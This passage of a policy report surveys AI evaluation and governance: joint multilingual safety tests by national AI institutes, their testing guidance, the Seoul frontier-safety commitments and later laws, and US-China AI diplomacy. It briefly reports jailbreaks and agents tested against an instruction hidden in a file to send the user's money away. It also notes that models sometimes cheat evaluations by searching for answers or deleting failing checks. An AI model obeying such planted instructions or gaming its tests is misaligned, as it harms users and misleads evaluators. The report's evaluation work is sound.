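For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, covering five categories of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the models' safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. The institutes also used a language model to score the answers, and its judgments differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), lists nine participants and leaves out the United States, although Adan and colleagues count it as taking part.

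The United States did not take part in the third exercise, which the other nine members conducted. In the part on leaks and fraud, an agent passed a task by behaving safely, for instance by refusing to find a fake passport or ignoring an instruction hidden in a file to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. In the second exercise, where the models only had to answer questions, the best results had been around 99%.

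That comparison is weak, as Seah and colleagues acknowledge, because the models and tasks had changed. The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. In one group of harmless tasks, an agent that did nothing dangerous still failed if it couldn't work the tools. Each model attempted only 156 tasks in each language, once each. At a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the test couldn't reliably rank languages with similar scores.

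The findings about method are stronger, and they show how the institutes revised a shared procedure. The second exercise used a single judge model, and participants worried that its verdicts might influence the human annotators. For the third, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet and added a second judge. The testers translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task. The first version of the instructions listed only ways to fail, so some safe results triggered failure flags, and the testers had to rewrite it.

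France then found another weakness in the instructions, which made each judge decide whether a task was malicious before scoring the agent's behaviour, although the testers already knew the answer. The judges sometimes got this wrong, for example by treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The French institute wrote a version without that question, which should prevent such errors, and tried it on a different model.

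Even with these changes, the better judge disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the worse one on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, so an institute that relied on them alone would have overstated the agents' safety in most languages.

### What the members agreed in July 2026

Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that others should in principle be able to repeat a test, and that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. The July guidance turns these points into steps for third-party evaluators, which test models for businesses and governments. It draws heavily on a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards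 agency that houses the US institute.

An evaluator first writes down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. It then looks for a suitable benchmark, a ready-made set of tasks. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 95% can't distinguish between them, and one that appeared in a model's training data may show only that the model memorized the answers.

Under the Network's guidance on comparability, evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but they need not always use the same prompts. A prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model can do, so each model may need its own prompt if the aim is to find its best performance.

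This freedom tempts evaluators to keep adjusting the prompts until the score looks right. To prevent this, they should split the benchmark, using two to five tasks to explore the model's behaviour, 70% to 80% to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The split works badly for a small benchmark. With 100 tasks, about 22 might be left for the final score, and a result near 50% would have a margin of about 21 points either way. A footnote in the guidance partly deals with this by explaining that the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

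Evaluators should start with small trials and keep complete logs of the model's answers, the judge's verdicts, the model version, the provider, the code and all the settings. They should also read some of the logs, because models sometimes cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or deleting checks that they fail. A good average score would hide this. Evaluators should also compare their results with the developer's and investigate large gaps, which can reveal a faulty set-up. But if they look for errors only when the results differ, their corrections will tend to bring their results closer to the developer's, even when the developer is wrong.

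The guidance's biggest weakness is its narrow scope. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or how much it helps a person do something dangerous. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which the Network named in 2024 as a subject for shared guidance. These are among the most important questions about frontier models. The members plan to cover agents next, but chose simpler automated tests first because new evaluators will probably start with them.

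Several members published papers on questions still open after San Diego. France's institute recommended that evaluators with little money first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Singapore's institute argued for testing whole applications as well as the models inside them, since people use the applications. Canada's institute wanted evaluators to disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon.

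### How guidance could become a rule

The guidance is voluntary, but other institutions could give it force, for example by including it in a technical standard. NIST has a group of outside organisations that writes "zero drafts" on AI testing, which are early versions of standards for submission to the private-sector bodies that develop official ones. The Network's guidance already builds on NIST's work, so those bodies could receive much the same method with the support of ten governments.

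Procurement would be quicker and would usually need no new law. A health ministry buying a chatbot could require every bidder to supply results and logs from an outside evaluator who had followed the Network's method, and sellers would comply to win the contract. If several large buyers did this, companies might use the method for all their customers, much as banks outside the Basel Committee's member countries came to follow its capital rules.

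The guidance could also help regulators and courts decide whether a company had tested properly. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be reproducible. A regulator could check a developer's records against the Network's list of what to keep, and laws that require audits could refer to the same list.

But the present text isn't ready for any of this. It mostly describes what evaluators "should consider", so a company could do very little and still claim to have considered everything. It also leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test is acceptable and what evaluators should put first when money is short. A standards body would have to turn the advice into requirements that a test either meets or doesn't. A mention in a political text, such as the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026, can raise the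 Network's standing but can't turn its advice into requirements.

### Why the Network dropped the word "safety"

The San Diego meeting also confirmed the Network's new name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain led the work on the guidance as coordinator, but it has no authority over the other members.

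Critics can reasonably see the change as a retreat. The Trump administration had already renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the renaming as a pivot away from safety. In 2024 the Network's members said they wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm, but the 2026 guidance opens with trust and "confident adoption", and one of its examples concerns software that screens job applicants. Oddly for safety institutes, the members also left San Diego unsure whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm.

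The other reading is that the United States stayed in the Network because its purpose became narrower and more technical. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting months after the United States missed the third joint test, and the administration remained a member while withdrawing from 66 other international bodies. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It would have been hard to use those reasons to justify membership of an AI safety body to the same administration.

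No public document shows that the United States would have left otherwise, and Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, so the change was not purely an American demand. Even so, the second reading explains American behaviour better. It doesn't refute the first, because the members seem to have kept the United States partly by concentrating on subjects nobody objects to. National institutes still test for serious dangers, but their joint publications have moved from testing models to advising others on how to test them.

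### Who can run the tests

Members had very different roles even in the joint exercises. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over what a test measures from control over the computers, models and money it needs. In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

Kenya's institute is the clearest example of a member that could help to write a test but may not have been able to repeat one alone. In the second exercise it judged and analysed the Swahili answers. In the third it wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and was one of only two members besides the lead to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, though apparently no computing power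 of its own.

National wealth doesn't fully explain why Kenya has no documented model runs, since Canada has none either, while Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises. The published records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Limited participation has a practical drawback, though. In the third exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, but the Network has no Indian member to investigate the Telugu and Hindi results, and Kenya did not control the tools that scored Swahili.

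Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of a test. This is realistic for models that anyone can download, since an institute would only need money to rent computers. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the institutes to the UN Scientific Panel so that decisions about what to measure reflect more of the world. The link might improve the choice of questions, but it would not provide computers for Kenya's institute.

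### Who gets the models

Even a wealthy institute depends on developers for access to the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to their models before and after release, but the agreements were not legally binding. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing models before release. Britain's institute also relies on developers to grant access voluntarily.

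In September 2026 the British institute lost some of that access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

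The institute is the best funded of its kind, and it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Its skill and good relations with developers did not protect its access once the American government objected. The Network could not help either, because it has no rule against one member asking companies to withhold models from another. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph story. Reuters relayed that story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, without confirmation from the White House or the companies. If the story is right, Britain has regained access on the same voluntary terms as before.

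The American government's arrangements are also unclear. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly mention testing, and that it puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, while NIST is only consulted. Nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI will test models provided under the order or continue separately under its own agreements.

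Which American agency tests new models matters to the Network's other nine members. CAISI helped write the Network's method and could give them results and logs in a form they know how to check. The National Security Agency has no such role in the Network, and much of what it learned would probably be secret. If American agencies see new models first, the other members could ask that CAISI run at least some of the tests using the common method and share the results. The Network's 2024 mission statement already provides for sharing results from national tests "as appropriate".

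## Which early commitments have later rules built on?

The Network's testing guidance is not yet binding, but much of what AI companies promised at the Seoul summit is now required by law in the European Union and three American states. It is less clear how much of that law came from those promises.

Evidence that one text influenced another comes in three grades. The strongest is explicit citation, where a rule's drafters name the earlier text they used. Matching wording is weaker. If two texts share an odd phrase or number, one was probably copied from the other, but both may have been copied from a third. The weakest is sequence, where one text came after another. Almost every rule on frontier models took effect after Bletchley, so judging by sequence alone would mean crediting that summit with nearly all of them.

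### What companies promised at Seoul

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, lists eight commitments that 16 companies accepted in May 2024. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable". They would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks showing how they were doing this before the Paris summit in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The text did not require them to report accidents.

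METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, introduced this arrangement in 2023, and a company first tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, points out that the Seoul text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The British and South Korean governments got companies in France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates to promise what a few leading developers were already doing.

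After the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, reported that most signatories had not fully kept the promise. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the watchdog's tracker showed that six companies had fully complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

Four more companies have signed since Seoul, and by December 2025 METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20. Two of the 12, Magic and Nvidia, signed after Seoul, so only ten of the original 16 had published a framework, the same number that the tracker had rated at least partly compliant ten months earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Zhipu AI among those that had published no framework, while IBM and Samsung had published only documents on related subjects. None of the three Chinese signatories had published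 a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The total was still 12 in September 2026.

A published framework may also leave out much of what the company promised. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, although the Seoul text called for both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

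The frameworks have also become weaker. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not properly identify 64% of the important changes and omitted 30% entirely. The exact figures need some caution because Zhu worked alone and used an AI model for the first round of coding, and no independent human coder checked the results. But the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, also concluded in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

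### From promises to law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice, which independent experts finished drafting for the European Commission in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and legislators amended it early in 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The table compares the EU and Californian texts with the Seoul commitments, and the two later state laws with California's.

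| Subject | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Strengthened: measurable risk tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Looser wording, but binding: developer describes how it sets them | Copied | Copied |
| Risk assessment | Strengthened: detailed steps throughout a model's life | Strengthened: summary with each new model; regular summaries on internal use | Copied in outline | Copied, with machine-readable summaries |
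| Publication | Changed: full framework to the regulator, public summary where necessary | Strengthened: legal duty to publish, and to justify changes within 30 days | Copied in outline | Copied, from 2028 |
| Not developing or releasing an unsafe model | Kept in substance: proceed only if risks are acceptable | Dropped as a direct duty | A ban on unsafe releases in the earlier bill dropped | Not restored |
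| Incident reporting | Added: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Added: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Strengthened: 72 hours | Strengthened: 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
| Outside checks | Strengthened: independent evaluation in many cases | Loosely kept: developer describes its use of third parties | An audit duty in the earlier bill dropped | Added: annual independent audit from 2028 |

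Politicians in New York and Illinois have explicitly linked their states' AI laws to earlier state laws. Governor Hochul proposed replacing New York's bill with the exact wording of California's law, and legislators then negotiated some of their own measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She said the result "builds on California's recently adopted framework" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Her approval depended on the amendments that brought the two laws closer together, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, Senate Republicans described SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

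The Illinois bill's wording also closely matches that of SB 53. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, from thresholds to the risks of using a model inside the company. The engrossed Illinois bill, a version from before final passage, lists the same ten in the same order and in almost the same words (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Both texts also define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

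Illinois also copied a weakness. Under both texts, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Stealing an entire frontier model without hurting anyone would therefore not trigger a report under that heading. But the EU Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

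Later states weakened some earlier provisions and kept or strengthened others. New York dropped the third-party audit and whistleblower protections from its earlier bill and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), but it kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois adopted that deadline and also required audits. Under the engrossed text, auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish their report with sensitive material removed.

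When California's governor signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. But copying a law is much easier within one country. State legislators share a language, a legal system and many of the same lobbyists, and the companies they regulate would rather follow one set of rules than three. These laws are strong evidence that an early text can spread, but not that it will spread between countries.

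The evidence that the laws came from the Seoul commitments is weaker. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They also cited an expert group that the governor had set up, but did not mention Seoul. A California Legislature (2025) analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to take "international approaches" into account in codes of practice, which could include the Seoul commitments but does not name them.

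One passage in SB 53 does seem to derive from the Seoul text, which let companies revise their approach if they gave their reasons "through public updates". Under SB 53, a large developer that changes its framework in an important way must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives a loose promise a deadline and legal force. Zhu points out that the justification still doesn't have to list every change, so a company can give general reasons and leave readers to discover which commitments it has dropped. The law now influences company documents as well. By Zhu's account, Anthropic has a separate compliance document that repeats the Californian duty "almost verbatim".

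The most demanding promise companies made at Seoul was that they would not build or release a model whose risks they could not control. The EU Code contains essentially the same commitment, but the American state laws do not. SB 53 does require a large developer to follow its own framework, so a company whose framework promises to halt in such a case could break the law by continuing. It can remove the promise, however, if it publishes a justification.

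### Would the rules have converged anyway?

Regulators who don't know exactly where a risky technology's dangers lie will probably ask companies to assess the risk, write a plan and report accidents, much as nuclear and aviation regulators do. Companies and governments might therefore have arrived at similar rules without Seoul, and several had already started. The European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of large AI models in June 2023, months before Bletchley. California's legislators introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before Seoul. It would have required written safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it and turned to the expert group. SB 53 then adopted key elements of that group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

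Similar needs can explain why rules have similar outlines, but not why they share identical details. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", a measure of the total computing used. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number and phrase. No technical fact required that number, and the EU uses 10²⁵ for its main threshold. President Trump has since revoked the order, but its definition survives in California and Illinois.

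The same test gives little evidence that later rules built on the Seoul commitments. The commitments have no distinctive number to copy, and their most recognisable word, "intolerable", does not appear in the state laws' provisions on thresholds. All four later texts deal with incident reporting, which the Seoul commitments left out, so the later drafters must have used other sources or their own ideas on that subject.

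The Seoul commitments probably mattered mainly because they increased the number of companies with frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published theirs within about a week of the February 2025 deadline, which strongly suggests that the deadline made a difference. California's legislators could then describe frameworks as established practice among major developers and present a legal duty as a way to bring everyone up to that level. They might have passed a similar law even if only three companies had had frameworks, but more companies would have had reason to fight it.

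Chinese companies made a set of safety commitments at home that mirrors Seoul's, according to a Carnegie Endowment article listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They may have borrowed from Seoul or reached similar conclusions about the same technology. Making similar commitments has not led companies to act alike, since the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had still not published frameworks in late 2025.

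### The Hiroshima code

The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started that May. Its 11 recommended actions include disclosing policies for managing risk and working towards reporting incidents. Both are now legal duties in California. The California duties are fairly close to the code in substance, but without shared wording or a citation, this shows only that the code came first, not that California drew on it.

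The code's influence is clearer in non-binding documents. Japan's April 2024 guidelines for businesses incorporate the Hiroshima principles for advanced systems. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework based explicitly on the code. Companies answer the same questions about how they test models, protect them and manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

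The OECD's questions let outsiders compare companies, which the Seoul commitments did not because each company designed its own safety framework. But the OECD does not check the answers against what companies do, so a company can answer every question and still have poor safety practices. A regulator could address this by requiring companies to answer the same questions and penalizing false statements, much as SB 53 forbids developers from making materially misleading claims about their compliance with their own frameworks.

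The OECD updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts the following month did not mention the Hiroshima Process. These texts are short and may leave out routine technical work that governments have not abandoned. Still, nobody used the summit to give the code more force. Unlike the summit series, the code has an organisation with permanent staff to look after its reporting, which is why it has survived so far.

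### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only one of these international texts that can bind states. Its signatories include Britain, the United States and the EU, but it binds only those that ratify it. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification in May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member.

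Even in force, the convention would contain little about frontier models. It requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks in another way. The EU intends to meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act, which it adopted before the convention opened for signature.

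Its reach outside Europe reflects who wrote it. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American and none was African, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee only in 2025, after the text was finished.

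The convention contains one of the best examples of international copying, its definition of an AI system. According to its explanatory report, the drafters drew the definition from the OECD, which had revised its own in November 2023. The AI Act's definition is also close to the OECD's. California's SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that can infer "for explicit or implicit objectives" how to produce outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". Both phrases are in the OECD text, but the evidence for copying here is matching wording, not a citation, and California may have taken the phrases from another law.

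Definitions are easy to copy because governments gain from using the same terms as everyone else, and adopting the OECD's definition commits them to almost nothing. Keeping the promise to stop building a dangerous model could cost companies billions, and only the EU has anything like that promise in its rules.

### Does EU law spread through its market?

An early rule can also shape what happens elsewhere without foreign legislatures copying it. Companies that want to sell in the EU may change their products for every market because making two versions costs too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The usual example is the EU's data protection law. After rebuilding their systems to comply with it, many companies saw little point in running a weaker version for everyone else.

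AI may be different. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra documents. They also cite Iradukunda's counterargument that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customising models for each market would be expensive.

Both could be right about different rules. Suppose a developer would lose €3 million a year in other markets by including the safeguards that the EU requires. If maintaining a second model without them would cost €10 million a year, the developer will sell the model with safeguards everywhere. But if the EU only requires a set of documents, and producing them for other markets would cost €3 million, the developer will produce them only for the EU. Rules that require tests before release are more likely to have effects outside the EU, because a company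 that sells the same model in Brazil has already tested it for Europe. However, the company can keep a product out of Europe altogether, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

It is too early to measure this effect for frontier models. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the EU has postponed its separate duties on high-risk uses of AI. Meta refused to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, Europe's leading developer and a Seoul signatory, last on safety. The ranking is embarrassing for the EU, but it came out before the Commission could impose fines.

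There is more evidence on whether other governments copy EU law, and most of it is discouraging for the EU. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter to AI governance but host no frontier developer. They credit the AI Act with originating "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept, and found that 16 of the 20 had provisions in at least three of the four areas they studied: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. So the vocabulary and general approach have spread, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. American states haven't borrowed much either. According to another study that Schwab and colleagues cite, SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules.

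The study by Schwab and colleagues is a working paper, and its method of counting provisions gives a minor guideline the same weight as a major statute. The counts also can't show where each provision came from. Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in the sample, may provide a better test. If they pass laws that contain the EU's risk tiers or reporting deadlines, their wording will match the EU's even though they had no obligation to follow it.

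## What happens when rival groups lead, and who is left out?

Kenya and Nigeria can borrow from EU law without permission. But a government that wants advanced chips, access to frontier models or a say in new rules usually has to deal with the United States or China. The United States now leads Pax Silica and China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and neither belongs to the other's group. The two countries have also been negotiating AI arrangements with each other since September 2026.

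### What China offers

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies. President Trump did not attend the summit. Xi said the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. By that November, China counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

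WAICO rests on a treaty and will have a headquarters, probably in Shanghai, so it should be harder to abandon than a declaration. But in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray classed more than a third of the international economic organisations she studied as zombies, which kept operating while making little progress towards their goals. Organisations did better if they could attract good staff and give them some independence. Being in Shanghai should help WAICO recruit, but giving staff independence from the host government may be harder.

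China promises help building AI capacity, which many governments say they want most. At WAICO's July launch, it presented itself as a partner that would help other countries develop AI at home and narrow the "intelligence gap", in contrast to an exclusive club. The experts whose private discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise were sceptical. They noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described the launch as more about optics than clear commitments. They also suggested that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models, which anyone can download, than through diplomacy.

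If that is right, a country can download the models without joining WAICO, and a member would lose very little by leaving. Membership would be more valuable if it offered other benefits, such as subsidised computing, training for officials or a vote on technical standards.

### What the United States offers

Pax Silica covers the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said the initiative was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries, and did not aim to isolate anyone. Ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which backs a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement has more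 signatories than the main declaration had, probably because it asks for less.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 asks for more and has only ten signatories. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the supply chains rely on. None of the ten partners that had joined in June signed. One of those was the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. So a smaller group agreed on a more demanding text, as the argument for starting small predicts, but it lacks a state that is very important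 to chip supply.

The Chinese foreign ministry responded the next day that it opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups. Several of the experts in July had worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make AI governance look like a contest between two blocs.

It is less clear what Pax Silica's members receive. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Even the combined maximum of $150 million would cover only a small part of the cost of one large AI data centre. According to Tanner and colleagues, several experts asked what the initiative had to offer without a public roadmap. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models after the US government held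 up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

Events in November probably did not reassure them. The day after the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips. Shipments to five countries now need a licence unless the company is headquartered in the United States, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains. Singapore is one of the five, although it had signed both the new declaration and Pax Silica's founding text. On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Partners such as India and the United Arab Emirates, which want that investment, would have good reason to object if he did this.

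### What the two governments have agreed with each other

On 24 September 2026, as he prepared to meet Xi in Washington, Trump said he did not expect any moves to put guardrails around AI, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Within two days, the US and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit.

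ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official September texts side by side. For the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese account is a state news agency report relayed by Global Times (2026), and the American account consists of remarks by Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The White House had not published a summary of the meeting when CNA wrote about it.

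| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | An "AI" dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, general rules | Both leaders want moderate rules for safety and will work on them together | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks |
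| Shenzhen, military use | No major military operation without human involvement | AI should always remain under human control |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House reported that Xi had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own texts still refer to AI. The disagreement is harmless so far, but it shows that official accounts of the same meeting can differ even on terminology.

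The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. This delay is not unusual. The United States and the Soviet Union took ten weeks to get their hotline running after agreeing on it in June 1963.

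A hotline needs little more than equipment and operators, but an incident channel also needs a definition of an incident. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, was breached during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. Only American companies were directly involved, so the US government might see no reason to tell China. The Chinese government might reply that the next such breach could happen in a Chinese network. Until the two governments settle questions like this, they could have a working channel and not use it.

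Trump himself is the source of the reported agreement on minimum guardrails. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails but had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which credited Reuters. On 20 November he told reporters that they would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. The Chinese embassy in Washington confirmed part of Trump's account. *Trump: Xi und ich sind für moderate KI-Regulierung* (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026) reported the embassy as saying that the countries should coordinate more closely so that AI always stays under human control. The embassy's statement supports cooperation but does not confirm any particular rule.

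Bessent made a more specific claim, that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would verify it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech account, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. It also reports that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A written agreement between the two governments extending that understanding to other weapons would be a real change.

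The talks may also be losing momentum. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made safety talks less likely, and that Chinese officials did not know whom in Washington they could deal with. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In the weeks before the summit, their armed forces were still working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, a much more familiar subject than AI safety. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves.

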